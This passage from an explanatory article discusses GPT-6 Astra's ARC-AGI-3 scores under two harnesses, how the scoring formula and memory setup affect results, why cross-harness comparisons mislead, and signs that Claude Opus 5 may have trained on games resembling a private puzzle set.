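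In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra produced an even larger gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter also uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
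| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model did far better with a fuller history than with its own notes, even though the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game. One likely reason is that notes, like the robot's log entries, can leave out the reasoning behind a conclusion. But the Provider Adapter both preserves the model's private reasoning and keeps a fuller record of the conversation, and the results don't show how much each change helped. If the setting "none" means that the model did no private reasoning, there was little reasoning to preserve, and the fuller record must explain most of the 61-point gap.

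The scoring may also exaggerate the difference in play. A level's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that solved every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. Some of Astra's lost points may therefore come from repeating work it had forgotten.

None of this shows that Astra would drop an old conclusion when it stopped being true. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed mechanics, so the model can safely reuse any rule it has worked out correctly. Changing a rule halfway through a game and comparing the two harnesses would test whether the model drops outdated conclusions. A model that can see its full earlier reasoning might recover faster because it could see which assumption had failed, or more slowly because it had more old text to follow.

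Scores from different harnesses shouldn't be compared. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% on that same harness against Sol's 7.8%. Newer models have appeared since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives no ARC-AGI-3 scores for them.

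Even an unfamiliar game can resemble something from a model's training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle built from common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing. On another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.
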